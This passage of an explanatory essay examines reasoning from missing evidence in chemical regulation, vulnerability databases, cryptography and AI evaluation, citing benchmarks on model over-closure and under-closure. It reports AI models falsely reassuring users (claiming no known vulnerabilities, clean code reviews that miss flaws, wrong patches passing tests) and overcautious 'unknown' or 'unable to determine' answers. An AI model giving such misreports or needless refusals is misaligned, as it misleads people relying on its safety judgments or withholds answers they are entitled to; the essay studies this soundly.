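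If every company complied, an entry listing no hazards would mean that someone had done the required tests and found none. The entry would still not cover effects outside those tests, and the rule exempts polymers and quantities below a tonne.

Not every company complies. In a 2019 statement reposted by Chemycal (2019), the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) reported checking more than 2,700 registrations in ten years. It could not take a substance off the market based on its checks, because national authorities were responsible for enforcement. BfR's *No Data, No Market?*, a set of slides on the website of Germany's risk assessment institute, puts non-compliance at well over 50% for nine years. The rate among all registrations could be lower if the agency chose to check the ones that looked weak. In *No data, no market* (2023), the campaign group ClientEarth argues that the principle has failed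 in practice, partly because the information requirements did not cover all substances.

The seller also usually interprets the data. According to Escher, the EU's inventory of classifications covers about 350,000 chemicals, but only 4,400 classifications, about 1%, are harmonized at EU level and legally binding. An AI model that assumes a chemical sold in Europe must have been shown to be safe is relying on a rule that many companies have not followed.

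### From bisphenol A to bisphenol S

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard plastics and the linings of food cans, and for decades they also used it in the heat-sensitive coating on till receipts. Chemists have known since the 1930s that it can act like the hormone estrogen. By the 2000s, many animal studies had linked it to reproductive harm, and the EU restricted its use in receipts from 2020. Escher writes that collecting enough evidence to restrict BPA took years and hundreds of test animals.

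Bisphenol S (BPS) has the same two rings of atoms as BPA, joined by a group containing sulfur instead of one made of carbon and hydrogen. It does much the same job in receipts, and some paper makers switched to it in the 2000s. A few tests on cells had already found weak estrogen-like activity, but there were hardly any animal studies. If someone had asked then whether BPS was known to harm people, "no" would have been an accurate answer. The label "BPA-free" was accurate too, although many buyers probably took it to mean "safe".

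Later studies on cells and animals found that BPS also disrupts hormones. In January 2023 the EU added it to its list of substances of very high concern, classing it as toxic to reproduction and as a hormone disruptor.

Chemists call replacing a hazardous chemical with a similarly hazardous one a *regrettable substitution*. Escher blames a legal system in which a slightly altered chemical is "initially presumed innocent", however closely it resembles a hazardous one. Dozens of replacements for BPA reached the market while regulators were still gathering evidence against BPA itself. Escher describes how Srebny and colleagues ranked these alternatives by their effects in a range of laboratory tests. All the alternatives with the bisphenol core were regrettable substitutions, though a few were marginally better than BPA. Only those without the core had a better hazard profile. Similarly, thousands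 of replacements followed after regulators restricted two of the "forever chemicals", PFOA and PFOS.

BPS resembles BPA, so a Bayesian calculation should have started with a high probability that BPS was harmful, just as it would start with a high probability of an interaction between two drugs that share an enzyme. The scarcity of hazard data could not lower that probability much, because few people had looked for harm.

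### Predicting harm from similar molecules

Toxicologists make the same inference, which they call *read-across*, when they apply results from a tested chemical to a similar untested one. EU suppliers may use read-across on a safety data sheet if they name the similar chemical and make clear that the data are not about the product itself.

Software can do it on a larger scale. Von Borries and colleagues trained models to predict, from a chemical's structure, the daily dose at which harm begins. They trained the models on 2,357 chemicals with known doses for reproductive and developmental harm, and 1,845 with known doses for other non-cancer harms. On chemicals held back from training, the best models were typically off by a factor of about four for reproductive and developmental harm and about five for the other harms.

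Each prediction also has a 95% interval. In tests, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, but they are wide. The median prediction for general harm among 126,060 marketed chemicals was 11 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. With an interval of average width, a chemical with that prediction might begin to do harm anywhere from about 0.2 to about 220 milligrams per kilogram a day. The predictions are precise enough to tell very toxic chemicals from mild ones, but not to set a safe limit.

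The method works best for chemicals that resemble several tested ones. By the researchers' rule of thumb, only about a third of the chemicals in their own tests were similar enough for a confident prediction. Resemblance can also mislead, because a small difference in structure can mean a large difference in toxicity. TCDD, the most notorious dioxin, differs from plain dibenzo-p-dioxin by four chlorine atoms, but the models' estimate of its harmful dose was about a million times lower. Predictions were also less certain for the most toxic chemicals, which were rare in the training data.

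An advantage of these models is that they always predict a dose, so they can't classify a chemical as harmless. Many older models sort chemicals into "toxic" and "non-toxic", and Escher shows that "non-toxic" can be badly misleading, because it often means only that the chemical had no effect at the highest dose tested. In ToxCast, a large US testing program, that dose was typically around 100 micromoles per liter. Every chemical damages cells at some concentration by disturbing their membranes, and Escher calculated that concentration for each chemical.

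In one ToxCast test, 5,756 of 6,744 chemicals did not poison the cells. But 3,843 of these dissolve fairly well in water, and the highest dose tested was too low to show even the most basic kind of toxicity. Another 198 were so greasy that probably too little of them reached the cells. About 70% of the "non-toxic" results were therefore no evidence against basic toxicity. They were some evidence against more potent kinds, at least for the soluble chemicals, and may be reassuring for someone exposed to a trace. But software trained on these labels learns to call chemicals "non-toxic" from tests that could not have detected basic toxicity.

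### Chemical safety tests for AI models

Most chemical safety tests for language models cover hazards that are already documented. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) has 765 multiple-choice questions, in line with US workplace safety rules, and 404 laboratory scenarios with potential hazards. It tested 19 models, which are now dated. All of them made mistakes, and the models adapted poorly to complex scenarios. Further training substantially improved the smaller models.

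*LABSHIELD* (2026) tested 33 models that can interpret images on multiple-choice questions and on more realistic laboratory tasks. High scores on the questions did not carry over to the tasks. Models that reason step by step were less likely to underestimate a hazard, and models that were good at spotting hazards made safer decisions.

*ChemSafetyBench* (2024) explicitly addresses false reassurance, and has over 30,000 test items according to *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025). In one illustration, a model wrongly assures someone that a substance is safe, and the person needs medical treatment after an accidental exposure. In another, a model wrongly confirms that a substance is safe to transport, which could lead to an explosion. The test's designers can mark such answers wrong only if they already know about the hazard, so these questions can detect a model that misreports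 existing data but not one that infers safety from missing data.

*onepot-Bench 0* (2026) comes closer to the problem of bisphenol S. Among other things, it tested whether 13 models refuse requests involving benign compounds, controlled substances and designer drugs. Some models that could tell well-known controlled substances from benign compounds did poorly on unfamiliar relatives of the controlled ones. These models may have memorized a list and treated anything not on it as acceptable, or they may have failed to recognize the resemblance. Refusing a request is also different from judging whether a compound is toxic.

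None of the four benchmarks appears to distinguish untested chemicals from those tested and found harmless. EU safety data sheets could supply questions that do, since suppliers must state why a chemical is not classified for a hazard. A researcher could ask a model about two chemicals, one that lacks data on a hazard and one with conclusive data that do not meet the classification criteria.

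## Software with no known flaw

A programmer who has a program's source code can read every line of it, whereas a toxicologist has no equivalent way to examine a molecule. A claim that software is safe can therefore rest either on the lack of an entry in a public list of flaws, or on a review of the code in which a person or an AI model reports no flaws. The probability of detecting a flaw depends on everyone who has ever examined the software in the first case, and on a single reviewer in the second.

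### How a flaw gets on a list

Most public lists of security flaws build on *CVE records* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Each record has a number and describes a flaw in particular software. A record exists only if somebody finds the flaw, realizes that it affects security and reports it, and an organization authorized to issue numbers publishes the record. Some companies don't request a number for flaws they find and fix themselves.

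NIST, the US standards institute, copies the records into its National Vulnerability Database and adds details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Many scanning tools use that list to match records to the software on a computer. If the list is missing, a search for the package can find nothing even though the flaw is public. An AI model that then answers "no known vulnerabilities" is misreporting the record, as ChatGPT did with Paxlovid and verapamil.

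Such gaps are now common. According to NIST (2026), submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the database has had a backlog since early 2024. The institute added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since April 15, 2026, it has chosen which records to work on and labeled the rest as not scheduled. It prioritizes flaws that the government lists as exploited and flaws in software that federal agencies use or that an executive order defines as critical, according to SecurityWeek (2026). A blank search result is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a hobbyist's package than for a government mail server. NIST has since asked for public input on modernizing the database (Poireault, 2026).

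The publication dates in vulnerability records can also be wrong. *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* (Gooding, 2026) reports that MITRE, the non-profit organization that runs the CVE program, has acknowledged inaccurate publication times in 87% of its own recent records. If someone asks a model whether any flaws in a package have come out since last month's update, a search by date could miss some of them.

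The number of recorded flaws is also a poor way to compare packages, because it reflects how hard people have looked. Suppose researchers have found and fixed 95 of the 100 flaws in a popular package, while nobody has examined an obscure package that has 20. A model that recommended the obscure package because it has no recorded flaws would be choosing 20 remaining flaws over five.

### What "not affected" means

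Most programs contain packages that other people wrote. When a flaw in one of these packages becomes public, customers of every product that contains the package want to know whether the flaw affects them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, helped develop a standard format for the answer. Its *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) allows four labels, each of which applies to a named product and one named flaw.

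| What the supplier has published | What it means | Is it evidence of safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | The flaw does not affect this product | Yes, for this flaw, if the stated reason is right |
| Fixed | These versions contain a fix | Yes, for this flaw, if the fix works |
| Affected | Users should do something about it | No, it is a warning |
| Under investigation | Nobody has reached a conclusion yet | No |
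| Nothing | The format implies no default | No |

A supplier that chooses "not affected" must give a reason. It can explain in its own words or pick one of five standard reasons, for example that the product doesn't include the faulty component, or that it includes the faulty code but never runs it. An outsider with a list of the product's components can check the first reason fairly easily. Checking the second takes substantial analysis, and a later version of the product might start running the code.

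CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022) defines the label "under investigation" as meaning that it is "not yet known" whether a product is affected. A model that summarized a supplier's page as "no affected products listed" would obscure the difference between this label and "not affected". The summary would obscure even more if the supplier had published nothing, since CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) treats publishing a label as a business decision for most suppliers.

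Even a complete set of "not affected" labels covers only known flaws. CISA's *VEX Status Justification* (2022) warns that new flaws may emerge and affect the product.

### What earlier silence had been worth

In 2026, AI tools made searching for flaws much easier, and people found far more of them. The security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new records of flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and says researchers found most of them with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). Another tracker counted slightly fewer, with 97,664 by November 14, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Monthly disclosures rose during the year, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google's researchers (Greig, 2026, *Google*, The Record).

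Some of the increase comes from new flaws in new code, not from old flaws that had gone unnoticed. More organizations may also now issue CVE numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks these numbers, so people file records that they once would not have. But these explanations can hardly account for figures like Oracle's. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in July 2026 and 309 in July 2025, according to Olivier (2026), in *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier*. Its products probably didn't become almost five times worse in a year, so many of those flaws must have already existed in 2025 without being on any list.

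PHP shows why popularity is weak evidence that software is secure. An estimated 70% of websites use this programming language, so millions of people have used its code and many experts have read it. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), its developers released emergency fixes on October 21, 2026, for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models. Wide use makes it likely that somebody will notice a crash or a wrong result, but it is much less likely to reveal a security flaw, because ordinary visitors to a website don't send the unusual input that triggers one.

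According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and Cornelißen reports that this share has stayed stable while the total has doubled. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gives a similar figure for flaws that AI tools found, although attackers had had little time to exploit those by July. In the podcast episode *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, Wilson (2026) argues that the number of flaws fixed in an update is a misleading measure of risk because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others.

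A blank record was weak evidence that a program contained no flaw, as 2026 showed. It was much better evidence that nobody would attack the program through an unlisted flaw that year, since attackers often rely on flaws that are already public. That protection can disappear in a day, when someone publishes the flaw. After the PHP fixes came out, attacks succeeded within days against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation by October 26, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

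Lists of exploited flaws are also incomplete, in part because they omit attacks that victims never notice. A rate of 1.4% would mean that about 1,400 of the first 100,000 flaws of 2026 were exploited. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of the year, up from 127 in all of 2025, and Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogs, listed 674 for eight months. The three figures use different definitions and periods, but differences this large suggest that no single list is complete.

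### "No known attack" in cryptography

Cryptographers rely on absence of evidence more openly than other engineers do. Their confidence in a cipher comes mostly from experts' failed attempts to break it, which can be strong evidence. The US government chose its current standard cipher, AES, in 2000 after a public contest in which rival teams spent years attacking one another's designs. Breaking a famous cipher greatly helps a cryptographer's career, so those who succeed usually have a strong reason to publish. After another two decades, nobody had published a practical attack on the full cipher, and the probability of detecting a serious weakness by then was presumably high.

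The same phrase can describe much weaker evidence. SIKE, a scheme meant to resist quantum computers, rested on an idea from 2011, and in July 2022 it advanced to the fourth round of a NIST selection process. Within weeks, two researchers used a theorem from 1997 to break it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The eleven years without a known attack did little to show that the scheme was secure, because only a small community had studied it in depth and few of its members knew the mathematics behind the attack.

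Some people who find a weakness keep it secret. In the 1970s, researchers at IBM discovered a powerful general method for attacking ciphers and kept it quiet at the National Security Agency's request. Academics rediscovered the method and published it around 1990. For well over a decade, anyone relying on the public literature would have wrongly concluded that no attack of this kind was known.

In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA within weeks. RSA is a method from 1977 for encrypting and signing messages, and 1024 bits is the key length. One weakness gets around older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). Researchers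 had not found either in decades of study. That failure was evidence of what human experts could do in the time they had, but weaker evidence of what they could do with AI agents.

NIST stopped approving 1024-bit keys for new signatures after 2013, even though nobody had publicly broken one by then. It did so because researchers had been factoring larger and larger numbers and had reached 768 bits in 2009. An answer that reports only "no known attack" leaves out that trend.

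### When a reviewer reports nothing

Suppose a change to a program has a 20% chance of containing a security flaw. A reviewer who catches 60% of flaws and never raises a false alarm reads it and reports nothing. Of 1,000 changes with this risk, 200 have a flaw. The reviewer catches 120 of these and misses 80, so 80 of the 880 changes that pass review are flawed. A clean review therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to 9.1%.

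Lowering the chance of a flaw to 9.1% is useful, but it doesn't justify saying "no problems found, safe to merge". If the same reviewer passes 20 such changes, and the changes are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one has a flaw. A second, equally good reviewer who makes unrelated mistakes would lower the chance for a single change to 3.8%. Running the same AI model again may help much less. If it misses the same flaws each time, the chance stays at 9.1% however often it reads the code.

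A clean review doesn't reveal the reviewer's catch rate, so researchers have to measure it on code whose flaws they already know.

### From GPT-4 to newer models

Researchers used to measure how well a model finds security flaws, usually by giving it many functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) and counting how many it labeled correctly. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed why this can mislead. In the test portion of its benchmark, PrimeVul, only 695 of 25,911 functions are vulnerable, so a program that called everything safe would be right 97.3% of the time. StarCoder2, which the researchers had trained for the task, scored 97.0%. It missed about 90% of the vulnerable functions when its threshold was set to allow false alarms on at most 0.5% of the safe ones.

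Ding and colleagues therefore also built 5,480 pairs, each containing a vulnerable function and the version after programmers fixed it. The two versions share at least 80% of their text. A model gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable function and clears the fixed one. Random guessing got 22.7% of the test pairs right. StarCoder2 got 2.3% right and called both functions safe in 88%. GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time, got 12.9% right when it reasoned step by step, and its usual mistake was to flag both functions.

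Newer models have not done much better on these pairs. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested seven models on 200 of them. Scores ranged from 7% to 18%, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 9% and GPT-5.2 at 8%. The table shows five of the models on the paper's other set, 1,000 pairs from PrimeVul and other sources. The last column uses Bayes' rule and the published rates to give the chance of a flaw after a model answers "not vulnerable", assuming a 20% chance beforehand.

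| Model | Both right | Flagged both | Cleared both | Chance of a flaw after "not vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 10% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 67% | 19% | 18% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10% | 41% | 45% | 18% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 cleared 24% of the vulnerable functions and 27% of the fixed ones. Because these rates are so close, its "not vulnerable" verdict barely changes the estimated chance of a flaw. GPT-5.2 cleared only 7% of the vulnerable functions, so its "not vulnerable" verdicts are the strongest evidence of safety in the table. But it also flagged 84% of the fixed functions, and a programmer who gets that many false alarms will probably start ignoring them.

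Fixed functions are an unusually hard test because they look almost exactly like vulnerable ones. These models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary safe code, so a clean verdict would be stronger evidence there than the table suggests. Some pairs may also be impossible to judge, because whether a function is safe can depend on what the rest of the program does with its input. Nobody has measured how well human experts would do on these pairs.

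Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models, most of them small, and 64 gave both functions in a pair the same verdict more often than chance. The models' verdicts depended largely on the text the two functions share, which doesn't include the fix. A "not vulnerable" from such a model may mean little more than that the code resembles code that is usually safe.

These scores are compatible with the thousands of flaws that AI tools found in 2026, mainly because a count of discoveries doesn't show how many flaws were missed. A tool that finds 1,000 flaws in software that contains 10,000 is extremely useful, but it has missed 90% of them. If it reported no flaw in a particular function, that would be weak evidence that the function is safe. The tests also lag behind the strongest models, and the models in them had only one function to judge, whereas a team hunting for flaws can let a model explore a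 whole program, run the code and confirm each suspicion.

### Reviews that look thorough

Commercial review tools can add to the confusion by reporting how much code they have processed. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested a feature, then in public preview, that comments on code changes before programmers accept them. They submitted code from seven collections that contain known security flaws, some planted on purpose. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments in total, mostly about spelling and style.

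For one collection, based on the network program Wireshark, Copilot reported that it had reviewed 878 of 898 files and generated no comments. That count shows how many files Copilot read but doesn't measure its chance of catching a flaw in them, so a reader could easily mistake it for a nearly complete check. The skipped files can matter too. In a collection of mobile apps, Copilot skipped the file that sets an app's permissions because it didn't support that file type.

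The reviews were also inconsistent. Copilot's first review of one web service had no comments, but when the researchers asked for another, it had seven, a few of them related to security. The researchers tested an early version of one product and submitted around a thousand files at once, which most programmers don't do, so the results don't show how review tools perform now. The test included no flawless code, so it doesn't give a false alarm rate.

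A reviewer can also get false reassurance from another tool. Many systems first run a *static analyzer*, a program that examines code without running it, and pass its notes to a language model. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested the effect of wrong notes on 11 model setups from four companies, using 916 PrimeVul pairs. In some trials, they gave the model a note falsely stating that a missing safety check was present. In others, the note falsely stated that a check was missing from code that had it.

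The false assurances did more damage than the false alarms. For five of the models, they reduced the detection rate for real flaws by 11 to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations, because they gave the model a reason to stop looking. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. If a false assurance cut the 60% catch rate in the earlier example to 41%, a clean review would leave a 12.9% chance of a flaw instead of 9.1%.

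An early experiment by Liu and Gao suggests a related problem. They gave one model 30 pairs, and it judged 11 correctly when it had the analyzer's facts. When they presented the same facts as a checklist to work through, it judged only five or six correctly, because it called more functions safe after finishing the list. The sample is small, but the model made the familiar mistake of assuming that the checklist covered every possible flaw.

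Telling the models to be skeptical did not reliably help. The best instruction worked on one set of pairs and failed on another. Having the model check each of the analyzer's claims against the code in a separate step, and then showing it which claims were false, worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

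### Why passing tests is not enough

Besides reading code, programmers usually run tests, which feed a program chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. At a conference in 1969, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", because there are usually too many possible inputs to test them all. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need 585 years to try them all. Most real programs take far more complicated input.

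Taken literally, Dijkstra's remark has the same weakness as the medical slogan about absence of evidence. A passed test is some evidence of correctness, and the rule of three shows roughly how much. If a program handles 3,000 randomly chosen inputs without an error, it probably fails on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs of that kind. That may be enough assurance for a program that sorts holiday photos.

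Passing random tests is weak evidence that software is secure, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. If one input in a trillion gives an outsider control of a server, random testing will almost certainly miss it, and an attacker needs to find it only once. Mathematical proof can rule out such inputs. But a proof covers only the properties that someone has written down, so a program can provably meet its specification and still do harm that the specification doesn't mention.

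Most benchmarks also use tests to decide whether an AI model has fixed a bug. The widely used SWE-bench gives models real bug reports from open-source projects and accepts a *patch*, a proposed change to the code, if it passes a set of tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) audited accepted patches from three AI tools and found that 7.8% failed the project's own full set of tests, which the benchmark only partly runs. The researchers also generated new tests to compare the accepted patches with human developers' fixes. In 29.6% of cases, the two behaved differently on some input. A bug can have several good fixes, so a difference is not always an error, but the researchers inspected the patches that differed and judged 28.6% of them to be certainly wrong.

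Another audit, *UTBoost* (2025), added tests to the same benchmark and found 345 wrong patches that had passed the original tests. Correcting the results changed the ranking of the AI tools. Both audits examined tools that are now dated, and newer ones may write better patches. But the audits exposed a gap in the tests, so a better model can still pass the same tests with a wrong patch. Even if a patch passed the audits' additional tests, some input that nobody has tried may still break it.

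## Do models reassure too readily or hesitate too much?

In the tests described so far, models erred in both directions. ChatGPT-5 warned about hundreds of drug pairs with no interaction on record, while Copilot read code with many known flaws and commented mostly on spelling. But the two tests differed in almost everything, so they can't show which way models tend to err. Three benchmarks from 2026 control what a missing entry means, and two of them keep everything else the same. They can therefore measure over-closure separately from *under-closure*, which is answering "unknown" when the source is complete enough to support "no".

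### When the model has to judge the source

The main part of CROWN-QA, which Min and colleagues published in August 2026, contains 2,500 pairs of questions. In one pair, similar to the earlier example about a phrase in conference paper titles, both questions list the same titles and only the source differs. The "master index" of the proceedings justifies a "no", but the "highlights digest" justifies only "unknown". Other pairs concern student records, grant rules, legal exceptions and medical contraindications. The weaker source is incomplete in half of the pairs, and in the other half it is complete but covers something narrower or different.

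Min and colleagues tested three small models. With a plain prompt that didn't explain when silence justifies a "no", over-closure rates were 37% for Qwen3.5-9B, 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76% for Gemma-4-12B. Their under-closure rates were 22%, 12% and 1%. All three said "no" too readily more often than they hesitated too much. Gemma got both questions right in only 23% of pairs.

The benchmark has equal numbers of complete and incomplete sources by design, and the consequences could be worse where incomplete sources are more common. Suppose 90 of every 100 safety questions rest on an incomplete source. At the rates above, Claude Haiku 4.5 would answer "no" to about 37 of those 90 and to 9 of the other 10, so about 80% of its "no" answers would be unjustified.

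The models did worst when only the name of the source implied that it was incomplete, as with "activity feed", "update bulletin" or "briefing summary". Under the four main prompts, they recognized such sources as incomplete at most 28% of the time, and Gemma under the plain prompt never did. They recognized implicitly complete sources, such as a "canonical register", 82% to 100% of the time, but a model that nearly always says "no" would also get these right. The researchers set the correct answers when they built the questions, and no people took the test. Some people might also hesitate over an "activity feed", which could list everything. It is much harder to argue that a "highlights digest" lists everything, and the models did almost as badly on it.

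### What prompting changes

The table shows how the two error rates changed when Min and colleagues explained the rule and then added other instructions. Each cell lists the over-closure rate first and the under-closure rate second.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule explained | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
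| Rule, and reason step by step | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule, and say "unknown" if uncertain | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule, and review the first answer | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |

Telling a model to say "unknown" when uncertain mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. Qwen's over-closure halved, but its under-closure more than doubled. Asking for a review made Qwen far more hesitant but Gemma more reckless.

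Compared with the rule alone, step-by-step reasoning raised the share of pairs with both answers right from 60% to 68% for Qwen, from 67% to 80% for Haiku and from 50% to 71% for Gemma, so it did more than trade one kind of error for another. But it made Qwen and Haiku slightly worse at spotting implicitly partial sources. In another condition, the models had to write down what the question covered and what the source covered before giving a verdict. When the verdict was wrong, the first mistake was usually in the description of the source.

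The results on real drug labels, where the models had to say whether the warnings section contained a phrase, are more encouraging. Under the plain prompt, Haiku correctly answered "no" for 87% of the full sections. But it recognized only 41% of the time that a single subsection couldn't settle the question, and only 19% of the time that the highlights couldn't, although the highlights state that they leave out necessary information. Qwen made the opposite error. It correctly answered "unknown" for every excerpt, but it also gave that answer for three quarters of the full sections. When the prompt explained the rule and asked for reasoning, all three models were right at least 85% of the time on every version of the label.

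That improvement may depend on labels showing their limits clearly, through numbered subsections and the statement in the highlights. Min and colleagues also tested the models on real lists of conference papers with some titles removed, where the gaps were only implied. With the same improved prompt, Gemma recognized 3% of these lists as incomplete and Haiku recognized 28%.

### Missing items in a clinical score

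*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a gap in a patient's notes matters and when it doesn't. It used 16 scores that doctors calculate by adding up points. One of them, CHADS2, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

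A doctor can check whether missing items matter by calculating the total twice, first giving each missing item its minimum points and then its maximum. The risk is high if the lower total is at least 2, and not high if the higher total is below 2. Otherwise, the missing items could change the answer.

| What the notes say about a 65-year-old | Lowest total | Highest total | High risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
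| Earlier stroke, nothing on the other items | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| No stroke, heart failure or diabetes, nothing on blood pressure | 0 | 1 | No |
| Nothing on any other item | 0 | 5 | Undecidable |

The paper gives 3 to 5 for a case like the one in the first row, apparently by mistake, but the verdict is the same.

Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models, each only on scores it had already explained correctly. With complete notes and the basic prompt, the models were right 93% to 100% of the time, and with gaps that didn't matter, 80% to 100%. But GPT-5.2 recognized only 3 of 28 undecidable cases (11%), and the best model on these cases, Llama 4 Maverick, recognized 64%.

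When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, they could see where the models went wrong. In 102 of the 125 errors they classified, the model had filled in plausible values for the missing items. For example, Gemini 3 Pro assessed a man with an inflamed pancreas using an eight-item score on which three abnormal results mean severe disease. Four results were missing. The model noted that three of those four would have to be abnormal, judged from the normal results that this was unlikely, and answered that the criteria were not met. It may have been right that severe disease was unlikely, but a doctor who read only the verdict would not know that it depended on an assumption about four missing results.

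In 18 of the errors, the model instead took missing information as enough reason not to reach a result. For example, GPT-5.2 added up 7 points for a newborn on the Apgar score, where 7 or more is normal. The muscle tone score was missing and could only have added points, but the model answered that it was unable to determine the result.

In a more forceful prompt, the researchers warned the models of terrible consequences and told them to choose "unable to determine" if unsure. Llama 4 Maverick then recognized 86% of the undecidable cases, up from 64%, but its accuracy on the decidable ones with gaps fell from 81% to 62%. Across all models and prompts, the two scores had a moderate negative correlation (−0.45), and the researchers concluded that reducing one error "inevitably" increases the other. Their results don't support such a strong claim. With the forceful prompt, Gemini 3 Pro improved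 from 43% to 67% on undecidable cases and stayed at 100% on the decidable ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 57% to 77%, also without a loss.

In October, the same team pointed out that the benchmark also has a design flaw. The researchers had created the incomplete cases by removing more and more facts, so the undecidable cases tended to contain the fewest. A model could do well by counting facts, even if it couldn't tell whether the missing ones mattered. In *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) therefore gave newer models pairs of cases with the same number of gaps and asked which case in each pair was decidable. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 34% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.5 on 42.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. At the highest reasoning settings tested, their error rates fell to 1.7% and 12.5%.

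The researchers then added one relevant fact to the undecidable case without making it decidable. With high reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5's error rate rose from 12.5% to 23.3%, which suggests that it partly treated having more information as having enough. GPT-5.5's rose only from 1.7% to 5.0%, a change that could be due to chance. *CLADE* (2026) found a similar weakness in much smaller models that answered questions from a page of text. Qwen2.5-7B abstained 84% of the time when the page didn't mention the answer, but only 55% of the time when the page gave just the answer's broad family. A partly relevant page may therefore be more likely to produce false reassurance than one that doesn't mention the answer.

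### When the prompt states the rule

Each prompt in ClosureBench, from November 2026, specifies whether to use the open-world, closed-world or local closed-world assumption, so the model doesn't have to judge the source. For the local closed-world assumption, the prompt also lists the kinds of fact for which the record is complete. One scenario is the earlier example of software with no recorded approval for release.

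Belardinelli and colleagues wrote 320 scenarios and asked about each under all three assumptions. The facts settle the answer in 128 of them, while the choice of assumption can change the answer in the other 192. The third column below gives the share of those 192 scenarios in which a model was right under all three assumptions. The last column covers questions under the local assumption where the record was complete on the point and the right answer was "no".

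| Model | Overall accuracy | All three right when the rule matters | "No" when the local rule requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71% | 18% | 5% |
| Mistral Small | 80% | 28% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90% | 69% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 77% | 62% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 96% | 78% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99% | 99.7% |

Overall accuracy doesn't show most of the problem. A program that ignored the rule and treated every missing fact as unknown would score 70%, because it would be right in every scenario where the rule makes no difference and on half of the remaining questions. But it would never get all three answers right when the rule matters. Llama 4 Scout's overall score was barely higher.

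Under the local rule, both DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium correctly answered "unknown" whenever a fact was left open, but they often wrongly gave the same answer when the prompt had declared the record complete. When asked for a decision instead of a truth value, these three models requested more information in 21% to 23% of the cases where they should have refused permission, and Llama 4 Scout did so in 46%.

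The questions were probably clear, since Llama 4 Maverick got a near-perfect score. It is an old model by late 2026, so the task can't require frontier capabilities. However, the scenarios come from templates and read like exercises in formal logic, so a model that handles them well may do worse with ordinary language.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

Most models tested on CROWN-QA answered "no" too often, while most tested on ClosureBench answered "unknown" too often. This may be because models have to infer whether a source is complete in CROWN-QA, whereas ClosureBench states it. But no model was tested on both, and the benchmarks also differ in style, so comparing their overall results can't confirm this explanation.

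CROWN-QA itself provides better evidence. When the prompt explained the rule and asked for reasoning, the three models got both answers right in 95% to 100% of the pairs where the text stated whether the list was complete or partial, but in only 6% to 15% of the pairs where the text implied it. These small models could apply the rule, but they usually couldn't tell from a source's name that it was partial.

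This doesn't explain why larger models in ClosureBench hesitated even after the prompt stated that a record was complete. Perhaps they usually answer "unknown" when a formal exercise has a gap, and a short list of exceptions isn't enough to change that.

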